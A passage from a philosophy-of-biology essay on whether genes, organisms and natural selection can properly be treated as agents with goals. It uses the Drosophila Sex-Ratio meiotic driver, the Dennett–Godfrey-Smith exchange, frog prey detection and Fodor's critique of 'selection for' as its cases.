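Gardner and Okasha disagree about groups of genetically identical individuals. In such a group, what is best for each member is also best for the group, so Gardner thinks biologists may treat either as the agent. A white blood cell that swallows a bacterium can count as a cell maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. Okasha thinks a trait with nothing social about it is an adaptation of the individual, not of the group. For example, if each deer in a herd evolved to run fast, it does not follow that the herd evolved to be fast.

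If only prediction matters, Gardner has the stronger position, because the two descriptions always give the same predictions. They are like Davidson's Fahrenheit and Celsius. Okasha can still be right about history, since a trait that spread because fast deer outlived slow ones has a different history from one that spread because fast herds outlasted slow ones. That difference matters to a realist about adaptation, but it matters to an instrumentalist only if it affects a prediction.

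### A real pattern of what?

Unity of purpose is a fact about organisms, and it would be one even if nobody had ever thought of calling them agents. Okasha is a realist about this unity but treats the wanting as a useful way to describe it. He calls this use of "want" metaphorical and says that the "goal" in it is the behaviour's evolutionary function. A summary of his *Concepts of agency in biology* similarly says of "as-if" agency in general that treating organisms as agents to understand them leaves open whether they really have the attributes of agents.

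Anyone who wants more has to contend with an equally short rival description. "The worker's traits evolved because they raised her inclusive fitness" covers the same fifty traits as "the worker pursues inclusive fitness" and leads us to expect the same of the fifty-first, but it mentions no goal. DiFrisco and Gawne argued similarly in 2025 that, outside the mental goals of some animals, adaptation is all there is to explain.

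Gardner defends agential thinking partly by claiming that people are good at reasoning about agents. Logical puzzles that defeat most people become easy when rephrased as problems about what an agent wants. This helps to explain why biologists prefer the version with a goal. If Gardner is right, a biologist who asks what a worker would want may notice an effect that one working through allele frequencies would miss. This gain is due to the biologist's mind rather than the bee's, so biologists with a different psychology might get on better with the equations.

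To test whether the bee's goal is more than an adaptation, one would look for cases where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. An animal that merely has an adaptation will keep doing what worked for its ancestors, whereas one that pursues a goal should change its methods when they stop serving that goal. The rats did this when they stopped pressing for food that had made them ill.

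Queens of the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* vary in how often they mate, and workers police one another only in colonies whose queen has mated with several males. This is what we would predict if workers pursued inclusive fitness, but selection could also have given them a rule that links policing to some sign of mixed paternity. Hammond and Keller point out that four ant species do not fit this prediction when colonies of the same species are compared. In three of them, workers adjust the colony's ratio of males to females in ways that suggest they can detect how closely related they are, yet they do not use this information to decide whose sons to rear. Workers with a general desire for inclusive fitness would use it for both decisions.

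Situations that the insects' ancestors rarely met are even more informative. Ants that have grown used to worker-laid eggs don't destroy them, and honeybees rear the young of Cape bees when they inspect the eggs but don't remove them. In both cases, the workers keep following a rule that used to serve their fitness but no longer does. We would expect this of an adaptation, and it doesn't support strong realism such as Fodor's.

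Dennett would give these failures less weight. He thinks there is no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it, and Okasha says this may well be true. Dennett defended agential views of evolution against the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in a 2011 exchange over the latter's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. On Dennett's view, a pattern that holds in ordinary hives but breaks down under parasites or in a laboratory is still a pattern, just as the bars in his frames are still bars when noise has switched some of the dots. He can fairly claim that the worker's pursuit of fitness is real in this sense, but the sense is modest, because the pattern consists of many separate adaptations that favour the same outcome, and a biologist can describe it completely without the word "goal".

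The worker may also be the wrong thing to credit with the goal. A lone honeybee worker would fail Bourrat and Barron's test of surviving and reproducing after a random move, since she cannot rear young without a colony. A swarm of a queen and thousands of workers would pass, but its members do not all have the same interests. Once the swarm has settled and begun to rear males, a few of its workers will lay eggs of their own, which the others will eat.

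## A sperm-killing chromosome and the gene as an agent

A male fruit fly normally fathers about as many sons as daughters. In the forests of western North America, some males of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* father only daughters, because their X chromosome destroys all the sperm that would have produced sons. The male loses about half of his sperm and gains nothing. This is the kind of exception to unity of purpose that Okasha had in mind, and it can't be explained by anything the fly is trying to achieve. Many biologists would say instead that the chromosome is trying to get into as many offspring as it can.

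### How the sperm die

A male fly has one X chromosome and one Y. Each of his sperm normally carries one or the other, and those with the Y produce sons. Sperm develop through meiosis, a pair of cell divisions that halves the number of chromosomes. Fuller, Koury and colleagues (2020) report in *Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation* that in males with the destructive X, which geneticists call Sex-Ratio, the first division is normal, but in the second the Y stays tightly packed and does not separate properly. The cells that should have received the Y never become working sperm, and more than 99% of the sperm that do develop carry the X. According to *Winter is coming*, a study of sperm competition in the same fly, the few others carry neither an X nor a Y and produce sterile males. Nobody yet knows how the X disables the Y.

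The genes responsible lie on one arm of the X, where three long stretches of DNA are inverted compared with an ordinary X. A female's two X chromosomes usually swap pieces when she makes eggs, but rarely where one of them has an inversion, so the genes inside tend to stay together. Fuller and colleagues managed to separate the youngest inversion from the two older ones. An X with only the older two still destroyed Y-bearing sperm, but far less effectively, and an X with only the youngest destroyed none. They estimate that the chromosome is about 800,000 years old and that the youngest inversion arose some 100,000 years after the others.

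### The arithmetic of its spread

An ordinary male passes his X to his daughters, who make up half of his offspring, while a male with the Sex-Ratio X passes it to all of his offspring. If he fathers *f* times as many offspring as an ordinary male, then for every 50 offspring that get an ordinary male's X, 100*f* get the Sex-Ratio X. The Sex-Ratio X spreads as long as *f* is more than ½, even if the male loses almost half of his fertility. Geneticists call a gene or chromosome a meiotic driver if it gets into more than half of the sperm or eggs.

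Females do not change this threshold while the driver is rare. Almost every female carrier then has one driving X and one ordinary X, and she passes on each of them equally often. But they do slow its spread. Let *e* be the driver's share of the X chromosomes in eggs, and *s* its share of those in the sperm that fertilise eggs. A daughter gets one X from each parent and a son gets his only from his mother, so while both shares are small, those in the next generation are

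*e*′ = (*e* + *s*)/2 and *s*′ = 2*fe*.

After a few generations, both shares change by the same factor each time, which is

λ = ¼ + √(1/16 + *f*).

If carrier males are fully fertile (*f* = 1), the driver becomes 28% more common each generation. If *f* is ½, its frequency stays the same, and if *f* is 0.4, its frequency declines by 7% each generation.

By this calculation, the driver would keep spreading even after it became common, and if every X in the population were a driver, no more fertile males would be born. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, report that the chromosome can sweep through laboratory populations and drive them to extinction. It has not done so in the wild. About 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico are drivers, and the figure falls steadily to zero in Canada. This gradient has hardly changed since the 1930s.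 Fuller and colleagues combined ten surveys, covering 26,459 flies, and found an average frequency of 13.5%.

One reason is that most females mate with several males. A carrier male delivers fewer sperm than usual, which is still plenty for a female who mates only with him. But destroying his Y-bearing sperm only removes some of the competitors of his X-bearing sperm, without giving him any more of them. If a female mates with two males and every sperm has an equal chance, a carrier with half the usual number fathers a third of her offspring instead of half. Then *f* is ⅔, and the driver increases by only 10% per generation. With ten males, *f* is 0.53, and the advantage almost disappears.

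On these assumptions *f* never quite falls to ½, so multiple mating can slow the driver but not stop it. Price and colleagues also cite a model in which multiple mating alone does not hold the driver at a stable frequency. They found that females with two driving X chromosomes have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. This has little effect while the driver is rare, because such females are then very rare, but the effect grows as the driver spreads. If *f* is ⅔ and females with two drivers have half the usual number of offspring, the driver stops spreading when a quarter of males carry it. That is close to the frequency near the Mexican border, which proves little because these are round numbers, but the calculation does show that effects of about this size could stop the driver from spreading. Price and colleagues also report that females mate with more males in the north,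 where the driver is rare.

### Selfish genes, jealous atoms and strategic genes

The British biologist Richard Dawkins popularized describing such cases from the gene's point of view. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he argued that organisms are temporary vehicles, while genes can survive for millions of years as copies. *The two languages of science*, an essay on metaphor, discusses the book's most notorious sentence, which calls people "survival machines" that genes have programmed to preserve them. Unlike most genes, a driver spreads at the expense of other genes in the same body. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) therefore count such selfish elements as a proof of principle for the gene's-eye view.

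The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in her 1979 article "Gene-Juggling", objecting that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied two years later that he had defined selfishness by its effects. In his sense, a thing is selfish if its behaviour improves its chances of survival at the expense of something else's, whether or not it has motives. This is a good answer to the remark about atoms, and the Sex-Ratio X plainly fits the definition.

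It is a weaker answer to the worry that readers will apply the word "selfish" to people in its ordinary sense. Dawkins did so himself in 1976 when he wrote that people are "born selfish", and thirty years later he asked readers to ignore the sentence. Veit (2021) notes in *Agential thinking* that Dawkins also came to prefer "The Immortal Gene" as a title.

The definition also leaves it unclear what "it" is. The DNA molecule in one cell of a fly's testis will soon be gone. In *The Strategic Gene* (2012), David Haig, an evolutionary biologist known for his work on conflicts between genes, proposed defining the strategic gene as the set of gene copies that produce an effect together with the copies that the effect helps to spread. In the fly, the copies of the driving X in developing sperm cells produce the effect, and the copies in the surviving sperm benefit. The set can extend beyond one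 body. When a honeybee worker eats her sister's egg, copies of a gene in the worker help copies of the same gene in the brothers that the colony rears instead.

Haig's definition identifies the beneficiary without mentioning a mind. But a scattered set of molecules is an odd sort of agent, and each is connected to most of the others only by common descent. Haig defends the language of strategy mainly as "a way for us to be smart" about evolution.

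### The exchange of 2011

Peter Godfrey-Smith, an Australian philosopher of biology, accepts that people are smarter when they think about agents, and thinks this is part of the danger. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he conceded that agential thinking can suggest good ideas, but called it "something of a trap". He borrowed the term "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis for the habit of seeing reasons, plots and strategies behind every outcome of evolution. He argued that people find explanations based on agendas so satisfying that they become reluctant to accept any other kind. He preferred to imagine a mutation appearing in a particular population and ask what would happen to the mutation. The calculation above does this for the driving X without attributing goals to anything.

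Godfrey-Smith also thought that the search for an agent had distorted evolutionary theory. An agent has to last long enough to reach its goal or fail. Bodies die, and sexual reproduction breaks up their combinations of genes, so a theorist looking for the agent in evolution will settle on the gene. The theorist may then mistakenly conclude, as Dawkins did, that evolution requires things that copy themselves very faithfully. Even without such copying, selection can make a population taller if tall parents tend to have tall children, for whatever reason. The biologist David Queller, who defended gene agents in the exchange, agreed with Godfrey-Smith about this.

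Dennett admired the book but not these parts of it. He called "Darwinian paranoia" a "brilliant propaganda stroke" and complained that he had expected many examples of biologists misled by agential thinking but found none. He then looked in Francis's book and thought most of its examples relied on a false choice between explaining a trait by how it develops and explaining it by what it is for, when a biologist can do both. Dennett thought that anyone who studies the arms race between transposons, pieces of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and the genes that restrain them would be astonished by this diagnosis.

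Dennett also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith himself had written that a larger organism "suppressed" the evolution of its cells, that one member of a group might "prevent" others from reproducing, and that evolution had to align "reproductive interests". Dennett did not think these phrases were mistakes, because he saw no sharp line between literal and metaphorical talk of agents.

In his reply, Godfrey-Smith granted the point about reproductive interests and about a sentence on "dealing with" a problem, but not the rest. He argued that "suppress" and "prevent" are mostly ordinary words for causes, and that a lid can prevent water from evaporating without intending to. He seems to be right, which considerably weakens Dennett's charge of a double standard. Godfrey-Smith also made clear that he was attacking the picture of evolution as a contest between agents that persist while bodies come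 and go, and that he did not object to selection, adaptation or optimality.

He admitted that he had no argument in principle against agential thinking as a mere aid to discovery. The only way to judge it would be to compare the results of biologists who used it with those of biologists who did not, which his book had not done. Instead, he offered a case from a 2009 paper by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which looking for an agent would mislead.

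The organisms in their model reproduce without sex. Some carry a gene, A, for making a useful chemical that their neighbours absorb. Others carry a different gene, B, for making the same chemical by another route. Organisms with both genes die, and some have neither. Suppose that A organisms always live next to B organisms, and that organisms with neither gene live next to each other. If an organism loses one unit by making the chemical and its neighbour gains three, then every A and B organism gains two units overall, while the others gain nothing. Both genes spread, although no organism helps another that carries the same gene. Someone who believed that altruism can survive only if a selfish gene receives the benefits would find no such gene here, and would wrongly expect the altruists to die out.

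Godfrey-Smith foresaw the reply that A and B are trading partners. He answered that this only restates the fact that each benefits the other. That is fair, but a biologist who used the restatement would have made the right prediction. The example refutes a general rule about who must benefit from altruism, but it doesn't show that the rule had misled anyone, which was what Dennett had asked for.

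Queller's defence was more practical. He asked whether selection would favour an allele that gives a full sibling one extra offspring and deprives a half-sibling of three. A biologist who thinks of the gene as an agent only has to weight each effect by relatedness, which is much quicker than building a model of the allele's frequency. The gain is ½ × 1 and the loss is ¼ × 3, so selection would not favour the allele.

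Queller also argued that the gene is sometimes a better agent than the organism. It is hard to see what an individual is optimising when selection keeps the sickle-cell allele in a population. But a biologist can predict the outcome by taking the allele's point of view, because the sickle-cell and normal alleles each do best when paired with the other. Queller warned that this works only if the biologist already knows what the alleles do.

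### Is there a lasting thing to have the goal?

Dennett and Godfrey-Smith also disagreed about what a gene is, which affects whether it could be an agent that lasts for 800,000 years. Dennett thought a gene is information, like a poem, and that strands of DNA carry it, while Godfrey-Smith thought the gene is the strand itself.

Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, whose genomes a computer reads and mixes as meiosis would. A machine then builds the resulting DNA and a doctor puts it into an egg. The child, Hal, is surely theirs, although none of their DNA went into him. Dennett took this as virtual proof that reproduction is the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is their child but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a computer could also blend pictures of their faces and build a robot with the blended face, and this would not show that faces are information,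 because an engineer can use a computer for a task that does not otherwise involve processing information.

Dennett could have made his point about the gene more simply by comparing it with a glider in the Game of Life, a pattern that passes from one set of cells to another. The Sex-Ratio X lasts in the same way, and describing it as one thing avoids an enormous list of separate molecules. But a pattern, such as a river's course, can last without having a goal, so Godfrey-Smith can accept that the sequence persists while denying that anything pursues a goal.

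Another question is where the agent begins and ends. Godfrey-Smith thinks most genes are too poorly defined to be competing individuals, because any stretch of DNA overlaps with others that selection also affects. Queller proposed treating single letters of DNA as the individuals. Godfrey-Smith replied that a population of letters can contain only four kinds of individual, so nothing new could evolve in it. A new protein would need many such populations to change together.

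Queller's stronger objection was that Godfrey-Smith accepted meiotic drivers as individuals although they have the same supposed defects as other genes. Godfrey-Smith admitted that this was a problem, but answered that many drivers hold together better than ordinary stretches of DNA because inversions protect them. The fly supports this, since only about one in 5,000 of the flies in Fuller and colleagues' ten surveys carried an incomplete set of the three inversions. But Fuller and colleagues also found that the chromosome can still swap DNA in the gap between two of the inversions, and that the three stay together largely because selection favours the complete set.

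The best candidate for an agent here is a block of more than 2,000 genes, most of which probably play no part in killing sperm. The block began as a smaller, weaker driver and later acquired the third inversion.

### Veit's bacterial cheats

Ten years after the exchange, Veit tried to provide the examples of harm that Dennett had asked for. He argued that agential thinking can stop biologists from thinking of alternatives.

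His main example is the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, the cells float separately until mutants appear that produce glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making glue slows a cell's growth, so cells that stop making it multiply faster within the mat, until the mat falls apart. Biologists call these cells cheats. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats could work like seeds, since they can leave the failing mat and start new ones elsewhere. Four years later, Rainey's group reported that, in an experiment, mats with a life cycle that included cheats became fitter than mats from which the experimenters removed them.

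Veit thinks this idea seems so simple in hindsight that the word "cheat" must have discouraged people from having it. His other example, from the biologist Corina Tarnita, is *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that forms spores in groups when starving. One strain could make spores only by exploiting others, and it made the cooperating population collapse. It then mutated into a strain that could make spores by itself and did better than the rest. Tarnita recommends the terms "producers" and "non-producers", which leave more hypotheses open.

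This is sensible advice, but the examples don't show much about agents. A biologist could drop the disapproval that "cheat" expresses and still think of the cells as agents. Veit himself asks whether the mistake was to call these cells cheats or to think in terms of agents at all, and says that nobody can easily tell in advance. Rainey and Kerr called their article "Cheats as first propagules", so they had the idea while still using the word. Someone might even have reached it by treating the mat as an agent and asking what it could gain from its cheats.

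A better example comes from work on X chromosomes. In 2019 the biologist Manus Patten used a mathematical model to find that mutations on the X spread more easily if they help males at females' expense than the other way round. Part of the explanation is that a mutation on a male's only X has its full effect, while a female's other X often dilutes it. Someone who imagined the X as an agent would plausibly but wrongly expect it to favour females in any conflict between the sexes, because females have two Xs and males have one, so an X spends two thirds of its time in females.

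Patten still sees a use for agents. In *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, Ågren and Patten (2022) propose that biologists use agents to think of hypotheses and mathematical models to check them. This would combine two traditions that meet in the study of genetic conflict. Students of animal behaviour have long used the language of agents freely, while population geneticists have mostly avoided it. Dawkins had asked for a similar licence in 1976, on condition that biologists could always translate their loose language back into respectable terms. Queller thinks the translation is often unnecessary because the metaphor works so well, but Patten's result is a good reason to do it anyway.

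### What the goal adds to the equation

The formula for λ predicts the driver's spread more exactly than any statement about what the chromosome wants. From talk of goals, we could predict that the driver will increase if it can, but not that it spreads only if male carriers keep more than half of normal fertility, or that it grows by 28% per generation if they are fully fertile.

Goal talk is more useful for suggesting what to put into the equations. If the X gains by killing Y-bearing sperm, we naturally ask who loses. The Y does, so we would expect resistant versions of the Y. The other chromosomes also lose once the driver has made males scarce. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if only a quarter of the population is male, the average male has three times as many offspring as the average female. A gene on another chromosome would then do better in sons, so it should spread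 if it suppresses the driver.

This prediction has held in several fly species. Price and colleagues describe how a driving X called *Paris* has spread from southeast Africa in the related species *Drosophila simulans* over the past few decades. Suppressors on the Y and on other chromosomes followed within years and restored normal numbers of males. In *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura*, Lyth, Gill and Manser (2025) found suppression in about 13.5% of their wild-derived samples from North Africa. In *Drosophila melanogaster*, a driver on a chromosome other than the X or Y kills rival sperm. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) found that its suppressors are widespread in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*.

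Biologists have looked for suppressors in *D. pseudoobscura* since the 1940s without finding any. The species can evolve them, since an isolated subspecies in Colombia completely suppresses a different, younger driver. Price and colleagues suggest that the Sex-Ratio X may have overcome earlier suppressors one after another until it became almost impossible to suppress. Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026), in *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, argue from the chromosome's evolutionary history that such an arms race probably shaped it. The other genes' interests may therefore explain why the driver is so complicated, but they are a poor guide to the suppressors the fly has today, because a mutation that would benefit those genes may not occur.

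Thinking about interests can also lead biologists to look in too few places. They have often supposed that suppressors will arise far from the driver, in genes that it harms without benefiting. Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, modelled this expectation, known as the "parliament of genes", and found that suppressors invade faster the more closely they are linked to the driver's position. This makes sense because a suppressor at the same position on the other chromosome of the pair protects the sperm that carry it, which the driver would otherwise kill. Someone thinking about agents could have worked this out, but only after noticing that positions near the driver are also near its target on the other chromosome.

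The goal also groups chromosomes and genes that work in very different ways. According to *Non-Mendelian transmission of X chromosomes*, drivers on the X disable Y-bearing sperm differently even in closely related flies. In some, the copies of the Y fail to separate, while in others its DNA does not pack properly as the sperm mature. Presgraves and colleagues describe more varied drivers elsewhere. A chromosome in maize gets into 70% to 83% of offspring because motor proteins pull it towards the cell that will become the egg. One in mice gets into 90% or more because it makes rival sperm swim badly. Some fungi have genes that make a poison that reaches all the spores and an antidote that stays in the spores carrying the gene.

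A biochemist would have no reason to group these together. Saying "they all want to get into more offspring" does group them, and it leads biologists to look for suppressors and hidden costs in each. But "they all get into more than half of the offspring" is just as short and supports the same search without mentioning a goal. This case therefore doesn't support realists who want the goal description to be better than its alternatives. Instrumentalists can keep the goal description anyway, because people find it easier to think with.

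It is also not always clear which goal a driver has. Maximum transmission in the next generation and long-term survival usually go together, but a driving X that spreads too successfully can wipe out its population. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, studied an X-linked driver in *D. melanogaster* whose protein collects in the cells that contain the Y. The next division again distributes the protein unevenly, so it kills only half of the Y-bearing sperm. Meng and Yamashita describe this as a way for drivers to "avoid suicidal success".

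That phrase is a small example of the trap Godfrey-Smith had in mind. Within a population, a version of the driver that killed more sperm with no added disadvantage to itself would replace the weaker one, even if the population then went extinct. Weak drivers may be the ones we see today because populations with strong ones died out, or because stronger killing brings too great a disadvantage or has not evolved, and none of these explanations involves a chromosome avoiding anything.

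Nothing in the fly's X chromosome represents the other chromosomes or how many copies of it exist, so it has no goal in Fodor's sense. Dennett can still treat its spread as a real pattern, as he does with the apple tree and the chess computer. But the chromosome never adjusts its methods, as a rat does when it stops pressing a lever for food that made it ill. It destroys Y-bearing sperm even where females mate with many males and it gains very little by doing so.

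## A frog that snaps at pellets, and natural selection as a designer

A frog will snap at a fly or a small dark pellet that passes in front of it. Most people would call the snap at the pellet a mistake. It is one if the frog's eye is for detecting flies, or for detecting food, but not if the eye is for detecting small dark things that move. The eye's function is whichever effect selection favoured, but past selection seems to fit all three answers.

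In 1959 the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported recordings from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. One type of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field and moved around. It hardly responded when the lights dimmed or the whole background moved, and Lettvin's group was tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers". More sorting happens in the optic tectum, the region of the midbrain where the fibres lead. Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments on toads showed that some cells there also respond to an object's shape in relation to its movement. A toad will turn towards a strip of card moving lengthwise, as a worm does, and mostly ignore the same strip moving sideways. None of this sorting depends on whether the object is edible, and a frog may starve among dead flies because they don't move.

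In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing within reach was an edible insect. A frog that snapped at flies was therefore also snapping at food and at moving dots, with the same effect on how many offspring it left. In 1990 Fodor used this example against philosophers who hoped to explain meaning by natural selection. He argued that a frog's success depends on how many flies it eats, not on how anyone describes them.

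### A coin detector moves to Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) argued that nothing needs to settle the matter, using the example of a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine's coin detector enters a certain physical state. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) put it into the same state. Engineers could build a more selective detector, but it isn't worth the expense while slugs are rare.

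Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has a different design from a US quarter but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal. The detector responds to exactly the same objects as before, and only the purposes of the people who use the machine have changed. Because of that change, the machine is now right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter, which counts as a slug there.

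Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explained that he chose a device as simple as a vending machine so that nobody would look for a deeper fact about which of its responses are errors. He challenged philosophers who believe there are such facts in more complicated cases to say what makes those cases different. Bennett had objected that nobody needs to solve the problem of error for a vending machine. Dennett agreed, since one can always describe the machine physically, but he thought talk of errors helps us understand how engineers improve such detectors.

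Dennett treated frogs much the same way. In his example, zookeepers rescue some frogs and feed them by launching edible pellets past them. The frogs thrive, and after some generations none of them has ever seen a fly. By then it would be odd to say that their eyes are for detecting flies, but the purpose didn't change at any particular moment. A frog has no owner, so Dennett put natural selection in the place of the machine's users.

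### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, compares biologists with archaeologists who have dug up a strange device. The Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions, and the evidence for this is that it would have made a good one. Biologists reason similarly when they ask why a certain bird lays four eggs. They assume that four is better than three or five, and work out what that would require of the bird's food supply and its chicks' chances of survival. If a prediction fails, they look for something they have overlooked. Dennett calls this adopting the intentional stance towards natural selection.

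The reasons that biologists find in this way need not have occurred to anyone. Some ground-nesting birds flutter as if they had a broken wing, which draws predators away from their chicks. In his 1983 article on animal behaviour, Dennett wrote out the reasoning behind this trick. The predator will soon find the chicks unless something distracts it. It would like to eat the parent, but will give chase only if it thinks it has a chance, so the parent should look unable to fly. The bird has presumably never thought any of this. Dennett called such a reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why the behaviour evolved, since birds that did this lost fewer chicks. Dennett asked who had recognised the reason and answered that Mother Nature had, "That is to say: nobody" (quoted in von Bülow 2014, *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*).

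Dennett thought that human purposes also derive from natural selection. Many philosophers hold that a computer's states have meaning only because programmers and users give it to them, while human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett agreed about computers but denied that human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, quotes his remark that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. In his view, the meaning of either list depends on the purposes it serves, and people have purposes because natural selection built them.

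In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) was surprised that philosophers dismissed this as too radical, because he considered the biology behind it uncontested. He wrote that everyone agrees human bodies come from a design process that tracks the "interests" of genes. That claim about the origin of bodies is true, but his critics were disputing a claim about what thoughts mean.

Nanay thinks even the biology is less secure than Dennett supposed. Dennett's argument depends on selection explaining why people have the minds they have, and the philosopher Elliott Sober had argued that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful trait. The other dies, and the survivor passes the trait to a daughter. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, and her uncle's death made no difference. The philosopher Karen Neander replied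 that selection does help to explain such traits when it is cumulative. Once selection has made a first improvement common, a second mutation is much more likely to occur in an animal that already has the first. Nanay also grants that Dennett may need to explain only why such minds are common among people, which selection can explain even on Sober's view. So Dennett relied on a contested claim, but the objection does little to refute him.

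Dennett thought that the purposes we find in natural selection are sometimes indefinite. If human purposes derive from selection, they can be no more definite than those. Old flat irons now work better as bookends than as irons, and their inventor's intentions don't settle what they are for. He argued in 1990 that fossils can't settle what an organ is for either. Where biologists have good evidence for more than one answer, he thought no deeper fact made one of them right, just as none decided between the rival accounts of Ella's mind.

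### Millikan's reading of the same history

Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, agrees with Dennett that natural selection produced minds, but thinks that what selection did is a plain matter of fact. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she asks why anyone should trust predictions from the intentional stance. Suppose the visible corner of a sheet of paper has marks on it that look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We have no reason to expect the rest of Stockholm on the rest of the sheet unless we think someone drew a map. Similarly, a few sensible acts by an animal give us no reason to expect more of them unless something designed the animal to act sensibly. Millikan therefore holds that the intentional stance rests on the design stance, and that an animal's design depends on its history.

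Biologists may never learn what happened to the frogs in some ancient pond, but something definite happened. Millikan warns against mistaking indefinite evidence for an indefinite history. She also thinks the usual argument for indeterminacy cannot apply to selection. An interpreter can change one of the beliefs attributed to Ella and compensate by changing several others, along with some of her desires. Natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so an interpreter cannot make such adjustments.

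Some indefiniteness remains, but Millikan considers it local. A peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. In the frog's case, she rules out the moving dot because the dot as such plays no part in how a flick of the tongue leads to the next generation of frogs. Suppose two frogs each snap at 100 small dark moving things. One catches 90 insects and 10 drifting seeds, and the other catches 70 insects and 30 seeds. Both have detected 100 dots, but the first frog is better fed and will probably leave more offspring. It makes no difference whether the insects are flies or beetles, as long as they are equally nourishing. By this standard, "food" fits the history better than either "flies" or "dots". Millikan herself leaves it vague whether the tongue works because of a fly, nourishment or certain proteins.

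Neander also relied on the history of selection but came to a different conclusion. She argued that the frog's visual system evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what its signals represent. On that view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, and its failure to get food is bad luck.

Neander and Millikan can agree about everything that happened to frogs. Moving dots triggered the tongue, and this was useful because it caught food. Once we know both facts, it is hard to see what else could show that the signal really means "moving dot" rather than "food", and Dennett is right to that extent. But the comparison with the coin detector makes the signal's meaning seem less definite than it is. People can decide which coins are valid in Panama, but they can't decide that lead nourishes frogs. The pellets in Dennett's zoo were edible, so the frogs' eyes were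 for detecting food both before and after the move.

### White fur and matching the snow

Fodor came to think that the problem with the frog applied to natural selection in general. In 2007 he asked in the London Review of Books whether selection had favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their environment, and answered, "Search me". In their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accept that species descend from common ancestors but deny that natural selection can explain how species came to have their traits.

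One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If every animal with a pump also has a thump, then any process that preserves one preserves the other. Biologists nevertheless say that there was selection *for* pumping, and that the noise came along with it. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument against saying so:

1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then something must be true about what would have happened if the two had come apart. Silent hearts that pumped would have spread, and noisy ones that didn't pump would not.
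2. This can be true only if selection is an agent with a mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the creature and its surroundings.

It would follow that there was never selection for pumping rather than thumping. Sober accepts the first and third steps. In his view, selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that serving the whisky and the ice in a drink separately would show which one makes people tipsy. Biologists can test hearts in the same way by muffling the noise, or linked genes by disabling one at a time.

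Sober had illustrated the distinction with a toy that sorts balls through discs with smaller and smaller holes. The largest balls are all red, the medium ones yellow and the smallest green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom because of their size, not their colour. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini objected that what a sieve selects for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the smallest grains and a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober replied that in both cases the sieve sorts by size and not by colour. He added that there is no such choice in nature, because there is selection for traits that increase survival and reproduction and not for traits that reduce them.

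Sober uses Fisher's model of the sex ratio to argue against the fourth step. If males outnumber females, mating is random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for producing daughters. This is true of any such population, and it implies what would happen if the numbers changed. Some philosophers would not call it a law, because it follows from its assumptions by mathematics alone. Sober answers that the second step is wrong if laws must be empirical, and the fourth is wrong if they need not be.

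In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini complained that their critics had misread them. They accepted that one of two linked traits can be the cause of an animal's success, and that scientists can discover which. But they argued that selection cannot run experiments or look inside an animal, and responds only to the correlation between a trait and success, which is the same for both traits. They also thought that Sober's definition made the theory empty. If selection for a trait just means that the trait causes success, they argued, then saying that selection favoured the trait because it causes success explains nothing.

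But the theory is supposed to explain why nearly all polar bears are white today, and its explanation is that white fur helped their ancestors, perhaps by hiding them from seals. Under Sober's definition, selection for white fur means that the fur helped the bears. The definition doesn't imply that white fur became common for that reason, since it could have spread by chance or because a gene for it lay next to a useful one. Selection also doesn't have to distinguish pumping from thumping in the way a scientist does, just as the toy doesn't have to recognise size.

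The argument therefore fails at its second step. A causal fact is enough to make it true that silent pumps would have spread, without a mind or a general law about selection. Sober is more cautious and leaves open whether every such fact depends on some law. Even if it does, the law might be one of physiology rather than selection.

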